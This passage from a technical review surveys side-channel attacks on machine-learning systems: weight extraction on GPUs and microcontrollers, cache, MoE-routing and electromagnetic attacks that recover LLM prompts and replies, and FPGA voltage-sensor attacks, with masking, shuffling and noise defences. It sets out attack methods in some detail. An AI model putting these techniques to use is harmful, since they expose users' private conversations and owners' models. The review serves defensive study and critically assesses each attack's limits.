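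To estimate the noise in real measurements, they reproduced BarraCUDA's experiment in the simulation, with random weights, random inputs and 12.24 million traces. As in BarraCUDA, the attacker received the correct values of all earlier weights before attacking each new one, so mistakes couldn't spread. A noise level of 850 gave results consistent with BarraCUDA's, with about 86% of first-layer weights and 76% of second-layer weights recovered exactly.

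They then attacked a trained EfficientNet-B0 processing real images, with the same noise and number of traces. The attacker now had to rely on their own earlier guesses, and recovered only 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly (about 293 of 864) and 1.74% of the second layer's (5 of 288).

These numbers apply to BarraCUDA's measurements and may be too pessimistic for better ones. The noise level is an indirect estimate, and Kraken's leakage model uses more of the signal in each trace. Qaiss and colleagues also tested only floating-point networks. They acknowledge that integer weights may be easier to recover, and small devices often use 8-bit integers. But Kraken needed chosen inputs to recover the complete first layer, so that result doesn't show that the attack would work on deeper layers. According to Qaiss and colleagues, no published attack had recovered every layer of a trained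 network of realistic depth from such a device by November 2026.

### Masking and shuffling

The standard defences also come from cryptography. Masking combines secret values with fresh random numbers in every run, so that the numbers the chip handles no longer depend on the secret in a predictable way. For a weighted sum, a program can split each weight w into a random number r and the remainder w − r, and compute two running sums:

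w·x = r·x + (w − r)·x

Each sum looks random by itself. The program has to keep the two apart, because adding them would expose the secret again.

Masking at least doubles the number of multiplications and makes activation functions harder to compute. If a neuron's value is −2 and the program has split it into 5 and −7, applying ReLU to each part gives 5 and 0, which add up to 5 instead of the correct answer, 0. The program therefore needs a slower procedure that computes ReLU without combining the parts. Splitting is exact with integers, but floating-point rounding could slightly change the result. An attacker can also try to defeat masking by combining readings from the moments when the chip handles each part. Kraken's method of combining several readings came from such attacks, though Kraken used it to reduce the number of traces needed.

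Shuffling randomizes the order of the multiplications in every run. With a filter of nine weights, a given moment in the trace corresponds to the attacker's chosen weight in only about one run in nine. The correlation falls to about a ninth of its original value, and since the number of traces needed increases roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, the attacker needs about 81 times as many. Summing the readings from all nine moments would reduce this increase. Shuffling adds no multiplications, but the chip must generate a new random order for each run and can't always read its memory in the most efficient sequence.

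Batina and colleagues recommend both defences but warn that their overhead can be very high. Both need a good source of random numbers, which takes up chip space and slows the computation. The researchers didn't measure this overhead for a neural network. The attacks work best on small microcontrollers, which also have the least capacity to spare.

In BarraCUDA, Horvath and colleagues suggest a lower-overhead way to make the attack harder on 16-bit networks. The program can start each running sum from the bias instead of zero, then add the products. The attacker then has to guess the bias and the first weight together, which means testing more than a billion combinations instead of 35,330. This adds no arithmetic, but it only works in layers that have a bias. EfficientNet's convolutional layers have none, so the researchers had to add biases to the first layer for their own experiment.

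## Recovering inputs, outputs and prompts

While model extraction harms the model's owner, side-channel attacks that recover a user's input or the model's output harm the user. The model may be free to download, which makes the attack easier because the attacker can study a copy in advance. These attacks use the same caches, counters and emissions as model extraction, and Mohammadi and colleagues list inputs with architecture and weights among the things an attacker can extract.

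An attacker trying to recover an input often has only one trace to work with, because a user may type a sentence only once. Weights stay the same from one run to the next, so an attacker trying to recover them can combine thousands of traces. In 2019 Batina and colleagues showed that one trace could be enough to recover a neural network's input if the attacker knew the architecture. A fully connected layer multiplies each input value by a separate weight for every neuron, so the same secret value affects many points in the trace. Other researchers had already recovered images from an FPGA's power use. Recent attacks on CPUs and GPUs mostly target the text that people exchange with language models.

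### Why looking up a word reveals it

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every token has a number, and a model's vocabulary may contain 128,000 of them. The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The embeddings are the rows of a large table in memory, so the software finds the right one at

address = start of the table + token number × size of one row

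If each row takes up 4,096 bytes, the row for token 1,000 begins 4,096,000 bytes into the table, and the row for token 1,001 begins 4,096 bytes later. A row is far longer than a cache line, so an attacker who knows which line the CPU just loaded also knows the token. Cache attacks can therefore recover text, even though they don't expose the weights.

Replies leak in the same way as prompts. A language model generates one token at a time and takes each new token as input for the next step, so the software looks up the reply's tokens too.

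The attacker can monitor the table with Flush+Reload if they share a copy of it with the victim. Programs such as llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, map the model file into memory. The operating system then lets all programs that open the file, including the attacker's, share a single copy.

### Reading the embedding table

In *Spill The Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B on a machine with an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU. Their attacker ran on a neighbouring CPU core and checked a list of tokens in a loop. A longer list covers more of the vocabulary, but each pass takes longer. The model's own data keeps pushing the tokens' rows out of the cache, so the attacker may return to a row too late to see that the victim used it. The CPU also loads nearby data in advance, which causes false hits at neighbouring addresses.

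The best list had 150 to 250 tokens, and the attack recovered up to 40% of the tokens in English replies from a single run. The researchers chose the most frequent words in film scripts, mostly words like "the", "and" and "to", so the missing 60% would contain most of the names and subject matter.

The attack did better on API keys, the long random codes that programs use to identify themselves to online services. Adiletta and Sunar tested a key format that contains only digits, hyphens and the letters a to f, so a short list covers most of a key's tokens. They recovered 80–90% of a key on average when the model wrote it once. Recovering the whole key took 9 to 66 exchanges, depending on the length of the list, and the attacker changed the list each time to look for the missing pieces.

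Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, monitored the whole vocabulary by dividing it among several threads. This was impossible at first because a feature of recent Intel CPUs treated the attacker's list of addresses as pointers and loaded the data at those addresses in advance, causing about 5.6 million false hits a second. The researchers avoided this by storing each address as its distance from a fixed starting point, so the list no longer looked like pointers.

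Gao and colleagues removed much of the remaining noise by using the timing of tokens in the reply. In one test, the model wrote about 100 tokens a second, so real hits came roughly every 10 milliseconds, while false ones came at random. A gap of 20 milliseconds suggests a missed token, and an extra hit after 4 milliseconds is probably false. They trained a second language model on artificial traces with random errors to make these corrections, so the attacker didn't need to query the victim's model or record it beforehand.

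Prompts are harder to recover because the model processes their tokens together, so the cache reveals which words the user typed but not their order. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" look the same. The attack used another language model to put the words in order, based on the recovered reply.

Across five models with 3 to 10 billion weights, the recovered replies were 94.8% similar to the originals, measured by the number of characters that needed correcting. The prompts were 82.7% similar on average, but only 32–34% in a set of long prompts averaging about 180 to 210 tokens. Gao and colleagues also measured similarity in meaning, which averaged 98.7% for replies and 98.0% for prompts. That score is less informative for prompts, because the reply reveals much of the question. In one test, guessing the prompt from the reply alone scored 91.5% for meaning, and adding the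 cache data raised this only to 96.9%. Character similarity rose more, from 55.2% to 76.2%.

The two papers give different explanations for why a CPU attack works when a GPU runs the model. Adiletta and Sunar suspect that the CPU and GPU keep synchronised copies of the table. Gao and colleagues say that most local software leaves the lookup to the CPU. Their tests support this explanation. With a GPU, the attack worked on nine of ten software packages and failed only on Hugging Face's Transformers, which does the lookup on the GPU.

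### A second lookup, without shared data

The CPU also uses another table to turn each token number the model produces back into text. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) attacked this step without sharing any of the model's data. They used Flush+Reload on the shared library code to detect when a conversion was about to start, then Prime+Probe to see which part of the first-level cache the conversion used.

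That cache has only 64 sets on their machines, so thousands of tokens look alike. A classifier correctly identified the token from one reading less than 1% of the time. The researchers instead sorted tokens into 64 groups and trained a language model to turn a sequence of groups into text. A group provides at most 6 of the roughly 17 bits needed to pick one token from 128,000, so the language model has to infer the rest from context.

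An AI judge rated 56–87% of the recovered general conversations and 78–93% of the medical ones as equivalent in meaning to the originals. The language model had trained on other replies from the same collections, so unusual text would probably be harder to recover. The attacker must share a physical core with the victim and send the model about 250 queries beforehand.

### Which experts the model chooses

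On a GPU, an attacker can exploit the mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, has 26 such layers, each of which uses six of its 64 experts for each token. There are about 75 million ways to choose six experts from 64, so even one layer's choice could in principle identify a token.

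Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, found that the choices do depend on the text. When they compared the tokens "I" and ";", 333 experts across the model showed a significant difference in use, while the more similar tokens "1" and "2" differed in only 87. The model processes a prompt all at once, so the attacker sees only how many of its tokens went to each expert:

load of expert i = number of prompt tokens for which the router chose expert i

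During the reply, the attacker can see which experts handled each token.

The researchers measured the experts' loads on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with a profiling tool that shows how many threads each expert uses. They say this doesn't need administrator rights, but NVIDIA had restricted its performance counters after earlier attacks, so access probably depends on the machine's settings. To track which experts the model used as it wrote its reply, they used the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small cache that records where recently used memory is located. The attacker fills the TLB with entries for their own data, waits for the model to write one token, and times a read from each expert's memory. A fast read means the model has just used that expert. This method identified 94.3% of the chosen experts, with errors where neighbouring experts shared a TLB entry.

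On an AMD CPU, the attacker instead asked the operating system to move part of each expert out of memory and checked which parts the victim brought back. This identified 99.2%. Both methods require the attacker and the victim to share the model's memory, which would be unusual for two unrelated customers on a GPU.

Ding and colleagues trained classifiers to turn these observations into text, using the experts that the same model chose for known text as training data. The first column of results below shows how well the classifiers did when given the model's true choices.

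| Target on DeepSeek-V2 Lite | True expert choices | CPU attack | GPU attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness in a short medical record with a known format | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Illness in a short free-form prompt | 56.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Tokens in a reply | 93.6% | 92.8% | 82.5% |

The attacker was choosing among 116 illnesses, so a random guess would be right less than 1% of the time. The result for free-form prompts is still a better guide to ordinary conversations than the near-perfect result for fixed records. Replies were also harder to recover when the attacker had trained on a different subject, with accuracy on medical replies falling from 91.5% to 76–79% when using true expert choices.

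Noise from other users makes the attack less accurate. When three other copies of the model ran on the same machine, the share of experts identified fell to 68.3% on the GPU and 81.4% on the CPU. Accuracy also depends on the model's design. The attack recovered the illness from fewer than 10% of free-form prompts to TinyMixtral, which has only four experts per layer.

Images can leak too. Ding and colleagues used the true loads from a model that describes pictures to identify which of 300 celebrities was in a photograph, and were right 25% of the time.

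### Emissions from a Raspberry Pi

The text-recovery attacks described so far need a program on the victim's machine. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) instead used an electromagnetic probe, held against the underside of a Raspberry Pi 5 board, directly below the processor. The Pi, a small computer, was running Llama 3.2 1B on its CPU.

They targeted the model's last step. By then, the model has reduced the text so far to a list of 2,048 numbers, the hidden state h. It multiplies this list by a public matrix W to get a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary:

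z = W·h

The multiplication takes about 22.5 milliseconds, and its emissions depend on h. Alhalawani and colleagues recorded 120,750 traces, each while the model wrote one of 50 words related to health or privacy, such as "cancer" and "depression". They converted each trace into an image showing how strong each frequency was over time, and trained an image classifier on these images. It identified the word in 97.2% of new traces. Classifiers given the raw signal were right only 5–7% of the time.

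This kind of classifier can only output one of its 50 training words, so the researchers trained another network to estimate h itself, from which the attacker can calculate scores for the whole vocabulary. For the 50 training words, the correct token ranked first 94.3% of the time. For 25 words outside the training set, the best version never ranked the correct token in the top five, but ranked it in the top 100 in 67% of cases. An earlier version gave related words such as "doctor" and "patient" for "clinic", so an attacker could learn the subject of a conversation without being able to read it.

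The hidden state also carries information about the prompt, because the model calculates it from all the preceding text. Alhalawani and colleagues trained a network on about 2.7 million prompts and their hidden states, which they generated in software from the public model. The network produced a prompt containing the right keyword in 88.7% of 1,024 tests when given hidden states estimated from the probe.

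However, every test prompt asked the model to say "hello" and one keyword. The probe took its reading just before the model wrote that keyword, so the attack may have detected the coming word rather than the prompt itself. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about longer or more varied questions. The researchers also fixed the processor's clock speed and used a signal from the device to line up the traces. They leave GPUs to future work and expect the higher clock speeds and parallel processing of GPUs to make the attack harder.

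### Leaks from the service

Some attacks on prompts exploit the online service, so they would work whatever chip ran the model, and hardware defences would not stop them. Chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces, and encryption hides the text but not the size and timing of the packets. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or used these patterns to infer the topics of prompts sent to 28 language models. Services also save time by keeping intermediate results and reusing them when a new prompt begins like an earlier one. A quick response can therefore reveal that someone else has recently sent the same words. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) used this to reconstruct private prompts in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*.

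### What protection costs

The simplest defence against the embedding attacks is to give each program a private copy of the model. When Gao and colleagues turned off file sharing in llama.cpp, the model took 17% longer to load, and running two or more copies used nearly 32% more memory. The operating system could still merge identical pages, so the owner would have to turn off merging too. Letting only approved programs share the file would be more selective, but Gao and colleagues found that local software lacked such controls.

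Private copies don't stop the attack in *Detokenization Leaks*, which needs only shared library code. Turning off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs run on one core at once, would block the published version. Weiss and colleagues cite a performance loss of 25–35% for this, a much bigger drawback than a slower start.

Software could also hide which row it needs by reading the whole embedding table every time. In the example above, it would read about 524 megabytes per token instead of 4 kilobytes. Adiletta and Sunar suggest adding random lookups and uniform access patterns. They expect this to cause a delay but did not measure it.

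Ding and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models run the chosen experts in random order or add noise to the router's choices. Random order may slow the model, and noise may make its answers worse. Restricting profiling tools and the system call that moves memory out would not slow the model, but would inconvenience developers who use them. Alhalawani and colleagues propose defending against the probe with shielding, a random order of multiplications, and masking. Neither group measured the slowdown its defences would cause.

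## Attacks on models running on FPGAs

The earliest attacks on neural networks running on FPGAs required access to the board or its memory bus. FPGAs also allow attacks without external instruments, because an attacker who can load a circuit onto the victim's chip can build a voltage sensor there.

### Measuring the board from outside

Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) inferred a network's architecture from an FPGA accelerator's memory accesses, as DeepSniffer later did on GPUs. *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* (Moini, Tian and colleagues, 2021) reports that the attack revealed the sizes of each layer's inputs and filters even when the weights were encrypted. According to Tian and colleagues, the attack also recovered weight values, but the attacker had to choose the inputs and monitor the memory bus.

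*I Know What You See* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2018; not the group behind Leaky DNN) targets the user's input instead. The researchers ran a handwritten-digit classifier on a Spartan-6 FPGA and measured its power supply with an oscilloscope. The attacker had to know the size and number of the first layer's filters, but not their weights.

The accelerator took in one pixel per clock cycle and computed one position of the filter. When every pixel under the filter was black and stayed black in the next cycle, few transistors switched and the chip used little power. The attacker could therefore mark the low-power cycles as background, which left a silhouette of the digit. With 3×3 filters, this method labelled 86.2% of pixels correctly, and a separate digit classifier recognised 81.6% of the silhouettes. With 5×5 filters, recognition fell to 64.6%. A single bright pixel anywhere under the filter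 raises the power, so larger filters make the digit look fatter and often make it look like an 8.

Wei and colleagues also considered an attacker who can run their own images on the accelerator beforehand. Each step of a 3×3 filter involves 12 pixels, which have 256¹² (about 8 × 10²⁸) possible combinations of values. This is too many to try, so the attacker builds a table that links known pixel values to the power used by nine different filters. During the attack, they look up the measured power and choose values that agree wherever neighbouring filter positions overlap. The recovered images had shades of grey and more detail. The best recognition rate in the paper is 89%.

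Other researchers recovered weights from FPGAs by correlation analysis. Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020) did so for a fully connected network with single-bit weights, using an oscilloscope on the supply pin. A single-bit weight has only two possible values, so the attacker has few guesses to test. Yoshida and colleagues (2019) used an electromagnetic probe and succeeded even though the accelerator's weights were encrypted. *MERCURY* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2023) lists about 60,000 runs for Yoshida's attack and about 10,000 for DeepEM (2020), which recovered both the architecture and the weights of a single-bit network. In all three attacks, the victim was a simple accelerator that researchers had built themselves.

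Gongye and colleagues (2024) attacked the AMD-Xilinx DPU, a commercial accelerator that customers receive as an encrypted design they can load but not read. According to Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, the DPU's electromagnetic emissions revealed how it divides up the input, how many channels and pixels it processes in parallel, and the order in which it works. An attacker needs this information to extract the weights, because the predicted signal depends on which multiplications happen at the same time.

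### A voltage sensor made of ordinary logic

When the circuits on an FPGA draw more current from their shared power distribution network, the supply voltage drops by roughly

V = I·R + L·(dI/dt)

where I is the current, R the network's resistance and L its inductance. The first term depends on how much current the circuits draw, and the second on how suddenly that amount changes. The drop is largest near the busy circuit but reaches the rest of the chip.

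Signals travel through logic more slowly when the voltage is lower, and a TDC measures this delay. It sends the rising edge of a clock signal into a long chain of identical elements and counts how many the edge passes before the next clock tick. The elements are usually carry chains, the fast connections that every FPGA provides for adding numbers. Moini and colleagues built a sensor with 256 elements, and on one of their boards the edge took about 25 picoseconds to pass each one. An adjustable delay in front of the chain lets the attacker calibrate the sensor so that the edge normally stops near the middle.

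Suppose the clock ticks every 20 nanoseconds and the attacker sets the first delay to 16.8. The edge has 3.2 nanoseconds left, enough to pass 128 elements. If a voltage drop slows everything by 1%, the first delay takes 16.97 nanoseconds and each element takes 25.25 picoseconds. The edge now passes

(20 − 16.97) / 0.02525 = 120 elements

so the reading falls from 128 to 120. The attacker doesn't need to know the voltage itself, only how the reading changes from one moment to the next.

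The ring oscillator is a simpler sensor. It is a loop of logic that switches on and off continuously, and it switches faster at higher voltage. The attacker counts the switches, but a precise count takes a long time, so it misses brief changes in voltage. Zhang and colleagues (2021), several of whom also worked on Leaky DNN, used ring oscillators to infer the structure of a network on an FPGA. Yan and colleagues note that Zhang's group tested separate layers and did not recover a whole model.

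By 2018, researchers had used sensors inside FPGAs to steal AES and RSA keys. Applying the method to neural networks was the next step.

### Matrix sizes from a tensor accelerator

The 2021 attack by Tian and colleagues targeted the Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA), an open-source design that can run many different networks. The TVM compiler translates each network into groups of instructions that load data, multiply matrices, do simpler arithmetic or store results. The traces are hard to interpret because one layer may take several groups, instructions within a group can overlap, and an ordinary processor next to the FPGA handles some layers.

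The researchers put the accelerator and a TDC sensor side by side on a Xilinx ZC706 board. Both ran at 120 MHz, and the sensor took a reading every five cycles, or 24 million times a second. To reduce noise, the researchers averaged 50 traces of each instruction group. ResNet-18 ran as 307 groups and MobileNet as 210, so recording every group would take 15,350 runs of ResNet-18 or 10,500 runs of MobileNet.

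The input values hardly affected the traces, so the attack works even if the victim processes a different image in each run. This helps an attacker who wants to recover the architecture, but also suggests that the traces contain little information about the weights.

Tian's group first ran single matrix multiplications, with overlapping instructions turned off, and varied one dimension at a time. Each of three features of the trace corresponded to a dimension:

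- The spacing between valleys increased linearly with the number of output channels, which the researchers varied from 4 to 16.
- The number of peaks gave the number of input channels.
- The depth of the valleys depended mainly on the batch size, the number of inputs the accelerator processes together.

An attacker could measure a few known sizes on their own board and use them to interpret the victim's trace.

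Real layers are much larger than these test multiplications, and their instructions overlap. The researchers measured the average distance, in sensor units, between peaks and valleys for four common types of convolution in ResNet-18.

| Output size | Number of 3×3 filters | Average distance from peak to valley |
|---|---|---|
| 56×56 | 64 | 4.72 |
| 28×28 | 128 | 5.07 |
| 14×14 | 256 | 7.88 |
| 7×7 | 512 | 13.30 |

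The first two values differ by only 7%, and Tian and colleagues don't report how much each value varies between measurements, so depth alone may not separate these two types. They also compared the pattern of peaks and valleys over the first 50,000 clock cycles of a group, about 0.4 milliseconds. The example traces differ clearly, but the researchers give no success rate, so it is hard to tell how often an attacker would identify a layer correctly.

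### Finding the right moment on a cloud FPGA

Many laboratory experiments use a wire or a program to trigger the sensor when the victim starts, but a real co-tenant gets no such signal. *A Practical Remote Power Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators in Cloud FPGAs* (Tian, Moini and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem on Amazon's F1 machines.

When VTA multiplied two 16×16 matrices there, the computation started about 1.5 seconds after the first data transfer and took up about a quarter of a millisecond of the trace. Capturing it by storing every reading would take a lot of memory, so the researchers' sensor stored only below-average readings, each with its timestamp.

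These longer recordings showed two large voltage drops, one when data started moving onto the board and another when the accelerator began to compute. The attacker's circuit can wait for both drops in turn and then record at full detail. The resulting trace closely resembled one recorded with a wired signal. The attacker has to try several thresholds before the trigger works reliably.

The researchers say that their 2021 method can recover matrix dimensions from such traces, but they don't report how accurate the recovered dimensions would be. They also tested two other accelerators. A systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass data to their neighbours, produced visible drops, but a circuit that only added lists of numbers did not, so the attack can miss light workloads.

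### From traces to layers and hardware settings

Both of these attacks rely on a person to interpret the peaks. *MERCURY* automates this step for NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator design. Yan and colleagues ran a small version of NVDLA on a ZC706 board and profiled it with 160 randomly generated networks of 2 to 16 layers each. Their classifier needs one trace of the victim and uses a technique from speech recognition that turns a long recording into a short sequence, even when the start of each item isn't marked.

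Twelve of the classifier's 16 labels are for convolution layers, one for each combination of four filter sizes and three filter counts. The other four are for pooling, fully connected, ReLU and softmax layers. The classifier does not estimate the width of a fully connected layer or the size of a pooling window, so even perfect classification would not recover the full architecture.

The paper's headline error rate of 1% was measured on the traces used for training. On test traces, the rate was 2% when the networks processed handwritten digits and 16% when they processed small colour photographs. Even the 2% seems lucky, because the other eight versions of the classifier tried on the digit traces had test error rates of 12–19%. The paper also describes about 2,700 training traces and 200 test traces "for each model", which suggests that the test used new recordings of networks already in the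 training set. If so, the results are little evidence of how well the attack would work on a design that was not in that set.

The attack also depends on the sensor's position, which the provider would probably choose in a shared cloud. Moving the sensor raised the error rate from 14% to between 25% and 51%. Adding training traces from each new position lowered it to 15–23%. In all these tests, the victim ran at only 10 MHz while the sensor ran at 150 MHz, and a script on the board started the recording and the inference together.

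Yan and colleagues also found that a second classifier usually relied most on parts of the trace near the beginning. They suspect that the leak occurs when the processor sends each layer's settings to the accelerator. If so, protecting only the arithmetic might leave the architecture exposed.

VTA and NVDLA reuse the same hardware for one layer after another. Dataflow accelerators, such as those that the FINN framework generates, give each layer its own circuit, so different layers can work on different images at the same time. Lomet and colleagues used a TDC to recover how many processing elements work in parallel in such a circuit and whether it uses 4-bit or 6-bit numbers. Earlier attacks on weights mostly assumed that the attacker already knew these settings, which are not part of the network's architecture.

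The researchers built eight versions of an accelerator for one small digit classifier, combining four degrees of parallelism with two number formats, and recorded 800 traces of each. Versions with more parallelism repeat their pattern of activity more often, but the difference is too faint to see in a single trace. The attacker's trained classifier still recovered the settings from one trace with over 95% accuracy, and it made no errors when the attacker averaged four traces.

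The test conditions were fairly realistic. The layers were all processing different images at the same time, the attacker did not know the inputs, and the processor next to the FPGA was running Linux. However, the attacker knew the framework and the network, and every layer had the same settings. A real design can use different settings in each layer, so the attacker would have to consider far more than eight possibilities.

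### Recovering images with an on-chip sensor

Moini and colleagues showed that a TDC could replace the oscilloscope in an attack like Wei's. Their victim, like Wei's, was a digit classifier with single-bit weights that processed one pixel per clock cycle. The attacker takes one reading in each cycle of the first filter, averages many runs on the same image, and removes slow changes in the supply voltage. The larger remaining voltage drops mark the digit, and the smaller ones mark the background. An image filter then removes stray pixels.

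The researchers compared the recovered image with the original by calculating Pearson's correlation coefficient over all the pixels. Attackers use the same measure to test guesses for a weight. The correlation was 79% on the best local board and 72% on an Amazon F1 machine, but these figures are not the percentage of pixels that were correct.

The victim had to process the same image about 200 times before the attack could recover a recognisable digit on a local board. The reported results used 3,000 runs on the local boards and 6,000 on F1. The researchers suggest that such repetition could occur with video, where one frame closely resembles the next. They randomly changed the lowest bit of the pixels in each run, as camera noise might, and found only a limited effect. Placing the sensor farther away, on another part of the chip, also made the recovered image worse, and the correlation on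 F1 fell from 72% to 55%.

The attack depended heavily on a perfectly black background. Raising the background brightness from 0 to 1, on a scale of 0 to 255, reduced the correlation on one board from 82% to 62%, although the digit was still recognisable. Photographs of clothes came out as outlines without texture.

*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (Etim, Erol and Szefer, 2026) extended image recovery to 224×224-pixel colour photographs. The victim was a single filter from the first layer of VGG-19, with no other part of the network on the chip. The filter's power use depended mostly on how many 1s each pixel's value contains in binary. This count is a poor guide to brightness, since 127 contains seven 1s and 128 contains only one.

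The researchers tried two approaches. The first assumes that the readings follow brightness, an assumption they call idealised. If the accelerator processes red, green and blue in turn, the attacker gets a separate trace for each colour. If it processes them together, the attacker gets a grey image and has to add colour with a colouring program. On five photographs, the average structural similarity to the original was 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match. Shrinking the photographs to the size the attack recovers and enlarging them again would alone limit the score to 0.78. The colouring program did not improve the average score, so its colours were plausible but invented.

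The second approach uses the number of 1s directly. Etim and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise photographs in which that number replaces each pixel's value. In a software test on 50,000 photographs, the classifiers picked the right category out of 1,000 between 59% and 74% of the time. That test assumed perfect readings, and the hardware results were much weaker. The researchers recovered nine photographs from real traces and gave each to seven classifiers. At least one classifier recognised each of the six photographs with strong contrast, but none recognised any of the three with low contrast. The best classifier got four of the nine right, and an attacker wouldn't know in advance which one to trust.

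Even these results needed favourable conditions. The researchers amplified the victim's power signal and slowed its clock to 25 MHz, whereas they say real accelerators in cloud FPGAs usually run at 100–300 MHz. The sensor's memory could hold only half an image, so the victim had to process each image twice. Copying the readings for one image to a computer took about 33 minutes. A faster connection would speed up the copying, but the amplification and slower clock make the leak easier to measure. Etim and colleagues argue that slowing the victim is standard practice and say that Moini's group used clocks of 1–5 MHz. However, Moini and colleagues list clocks of 50–120 MHz for their boards, so the newer attack had the easier clock speed.

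### Who shares an FPGA

The main objection to the remote attacks is that the attacker may never get onto the victim's chip, since Amazon doesn't share an FPGA between customers on its F1 and F2 machines. For the F1 experiments, the researchers rented a whole FPGA and loaded both the victim's circuit and the attacker's onto it. The experiments show that a TDC works with Amazon's power supply and next to the interface circuitry that Amazon installs on every chip, but not that one customer can spy on another. Yan and colleagues write that cloud providers generally let several users share an FPGA, and they name F1 as an example of a cloud FPGA, although F1 doesn't allow this sharing.

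Etim and colleagues accept the objection but reply that researchers have developed several ways to share FPGAs, that cloud providers are exploring sharing to make better use of the hardware, and that the risks should be understood before sharing becomes common. This is a good reason to study the attacks, but it isn't evidence of a present danger. Researchers had proposed systems for running several users' designs on one FPGA by the mid-2010s, yet Amazon still chose single-customer FPGAs for F2, which became generally available in December 2024.

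Moini and colleagues raise a more immediate possibility that doesn't involve the cloud. Companies often combine their own circuits with ready-made ones from other suppliers on a single FPGA. A dishonest supplier could hide a voltage sensor in one of these circuits and record voltage changes while a neural network runs beside it. The supplier would also need a way to get the recordings out of the device.

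If providers did allow sharing, other tenants would add noise. None of the experiments included a third tenant, and Etim and colleagues say that adding one could make their attack difficult or impossible without sophisticated filtering.

### Detecting sensors and adding noise

Giving each customer a whole FPGA prevents attacks by co-tenants, but leaves part of the chip idle when a design is small. A provider that wants to allow sharing could inspect each customer's bitstream for sensors before loading it. Scanners such as FPGADefender look for ring oscillators, which can be recognized because their logic feeds back into itself.

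A TDC is harder to reject because it contains no such loop, and its main component, the carry chain, also appears in every ordinary adder. Lomet and colleagues add that attackers can build sensors from arithmetic units, which are similarly hard to ban. Tian and colleagues expect skilled attackers to design versions of both ring oscillators and TDCs that scanners miss. Stricter rules would catch more of these sensors but probably also reject some legitimate designs.

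Another defence is to hide the victim's activity with an active fence, a group of nearby circuits that draw varying amounts of power. Tian and colleagues recommend making the fence's random voltage drops as deep as those that mark the start of a computation, so that the attacker's trigger fires at the wrong time. The fence takes up extra space and power, and an attacker who can observe many runs can average out much of the random noise.

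Yan, Chang and Zhang (2023), in *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks*, designed noise to fool the attacker's classifier, in the way an adversarial example fools an image classifier. If T is the victim's trace, M its true architecture and f the attacker's classifier, their AIAShield system looks for noise Δt that maximises

L( f(T + Δt), M )

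where L measures how different two architectures are. Ring oscillators on the FPGA then produce this noise by switching on and off at the calculated moments. In another mode, the system searches for an architecture that performs as badly as possible and steers the attacker towards it. An attacker who trains the wrong architecture may still get an accurate network, so this can do more harm to a thief than simply causing errors.

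The owner doesn't know which classifier the attacker uses, so AIAShield calculates noise that fools a substitute classifier and relies on the same noise fooling others. Yan and colleagues report that this worked across a range of attack models on NVDLA, and that their noise reduced the attacker's accuracy more than ordinary random noise did. An attacker who knew about the defence could try training on traces recorded with it switched on. AIAShield also needs ring oscillators, which bitstream scanners look for, so a cloud provider would have to exempt it from scanning or run it for the customer.

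Changing the input is a third option, but the version that Etim and colleagues tested reduced the victim's accuracy more than the attacker's. They replaced each pixel's value with a nearby one that has a different number of 1s in binary. With the smallest changes they tried, a VGG-19 victim's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 28.5%, while the attacker's VGG-19 classifier fell only from 63.6% to 60.6%. The replacement changed each pixel's brightness by almost the maximum allowed but the number of 1s by only one. A rule that changed the brightness less and the number of 1s more, such as replacing 128 with 127, might protect the image better, but the researchers have not yet tested one. Moini and colleagues suggest processing the pixels in a new random order for each image, which would leave their values unchanged.

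## How CPU and GPU attacks compare with FPGA attacks

The table compares 15 of the attacks described so far by where the attacker stood, what they recovered and what they had to assume.

| Platform | Attack | Attacker's position | Signal | Recovered | Largest victims | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | Cache Telepathy | Program on the same machine | Cache timing | Shortlist of architectures | ResNet-50 | Known matrix library |
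| CPU | DeepCache | Program on the same machine | Cache timing | Layers and settings | VGG-16, ResNet-18 | Similar layers in the attacker's database |
| CPU | DeepTheft | Program on the same machine | Energy counter | Architecture | Common image networks | Readable counter |
| Microcontroller | CSI NN | Probe at the chip | Electromagnetic | Architecture and weights | About 280,000 weights | Known inputs |
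| GPU | Leaky DNN | Program on the same GPU | Performance counters | Architecture | VGG-16 | Old driver |
| GPU | Behind Bars | Program in another partition | Read delays | Which of 20 models | About 1 billion weights | Victim is on the list |
| GPU | Hermes | Instrument on the PCIe link | The data itself | Architecture and exact weights | 15 million weights | Unencrypted link |
| GPU | Maia and colleagues | Sensor at the power cable | Magnetic field | Architecture | 514 operations | Similar GPU for practice |
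| GPU | ModelSpy | Antenna up to 6 metres away | Radio | Approximate architecture | ResNet-101, BERT | Known software, similar GPU |
| GPU | BarraCUDA | Probe beside the chip | Electromagnetic | Weights from two layers | EfficientNet | Known architecture |
| GPU | Kraken | Probe at the chip | Electromagnetic | 288 weights | Two-layer network | Chosen inputs |
| FPGA | Dubey and colleagues | Oscilloscope on the supply | Power | Single-bit weights | Digit classifier | Known circuit |
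| FPGA | Tian and colleagues (2021) | Circuit on the same FPGA | Supply voltage | Approximate matrix sizes | ResNet-18 | Shared FPGA |
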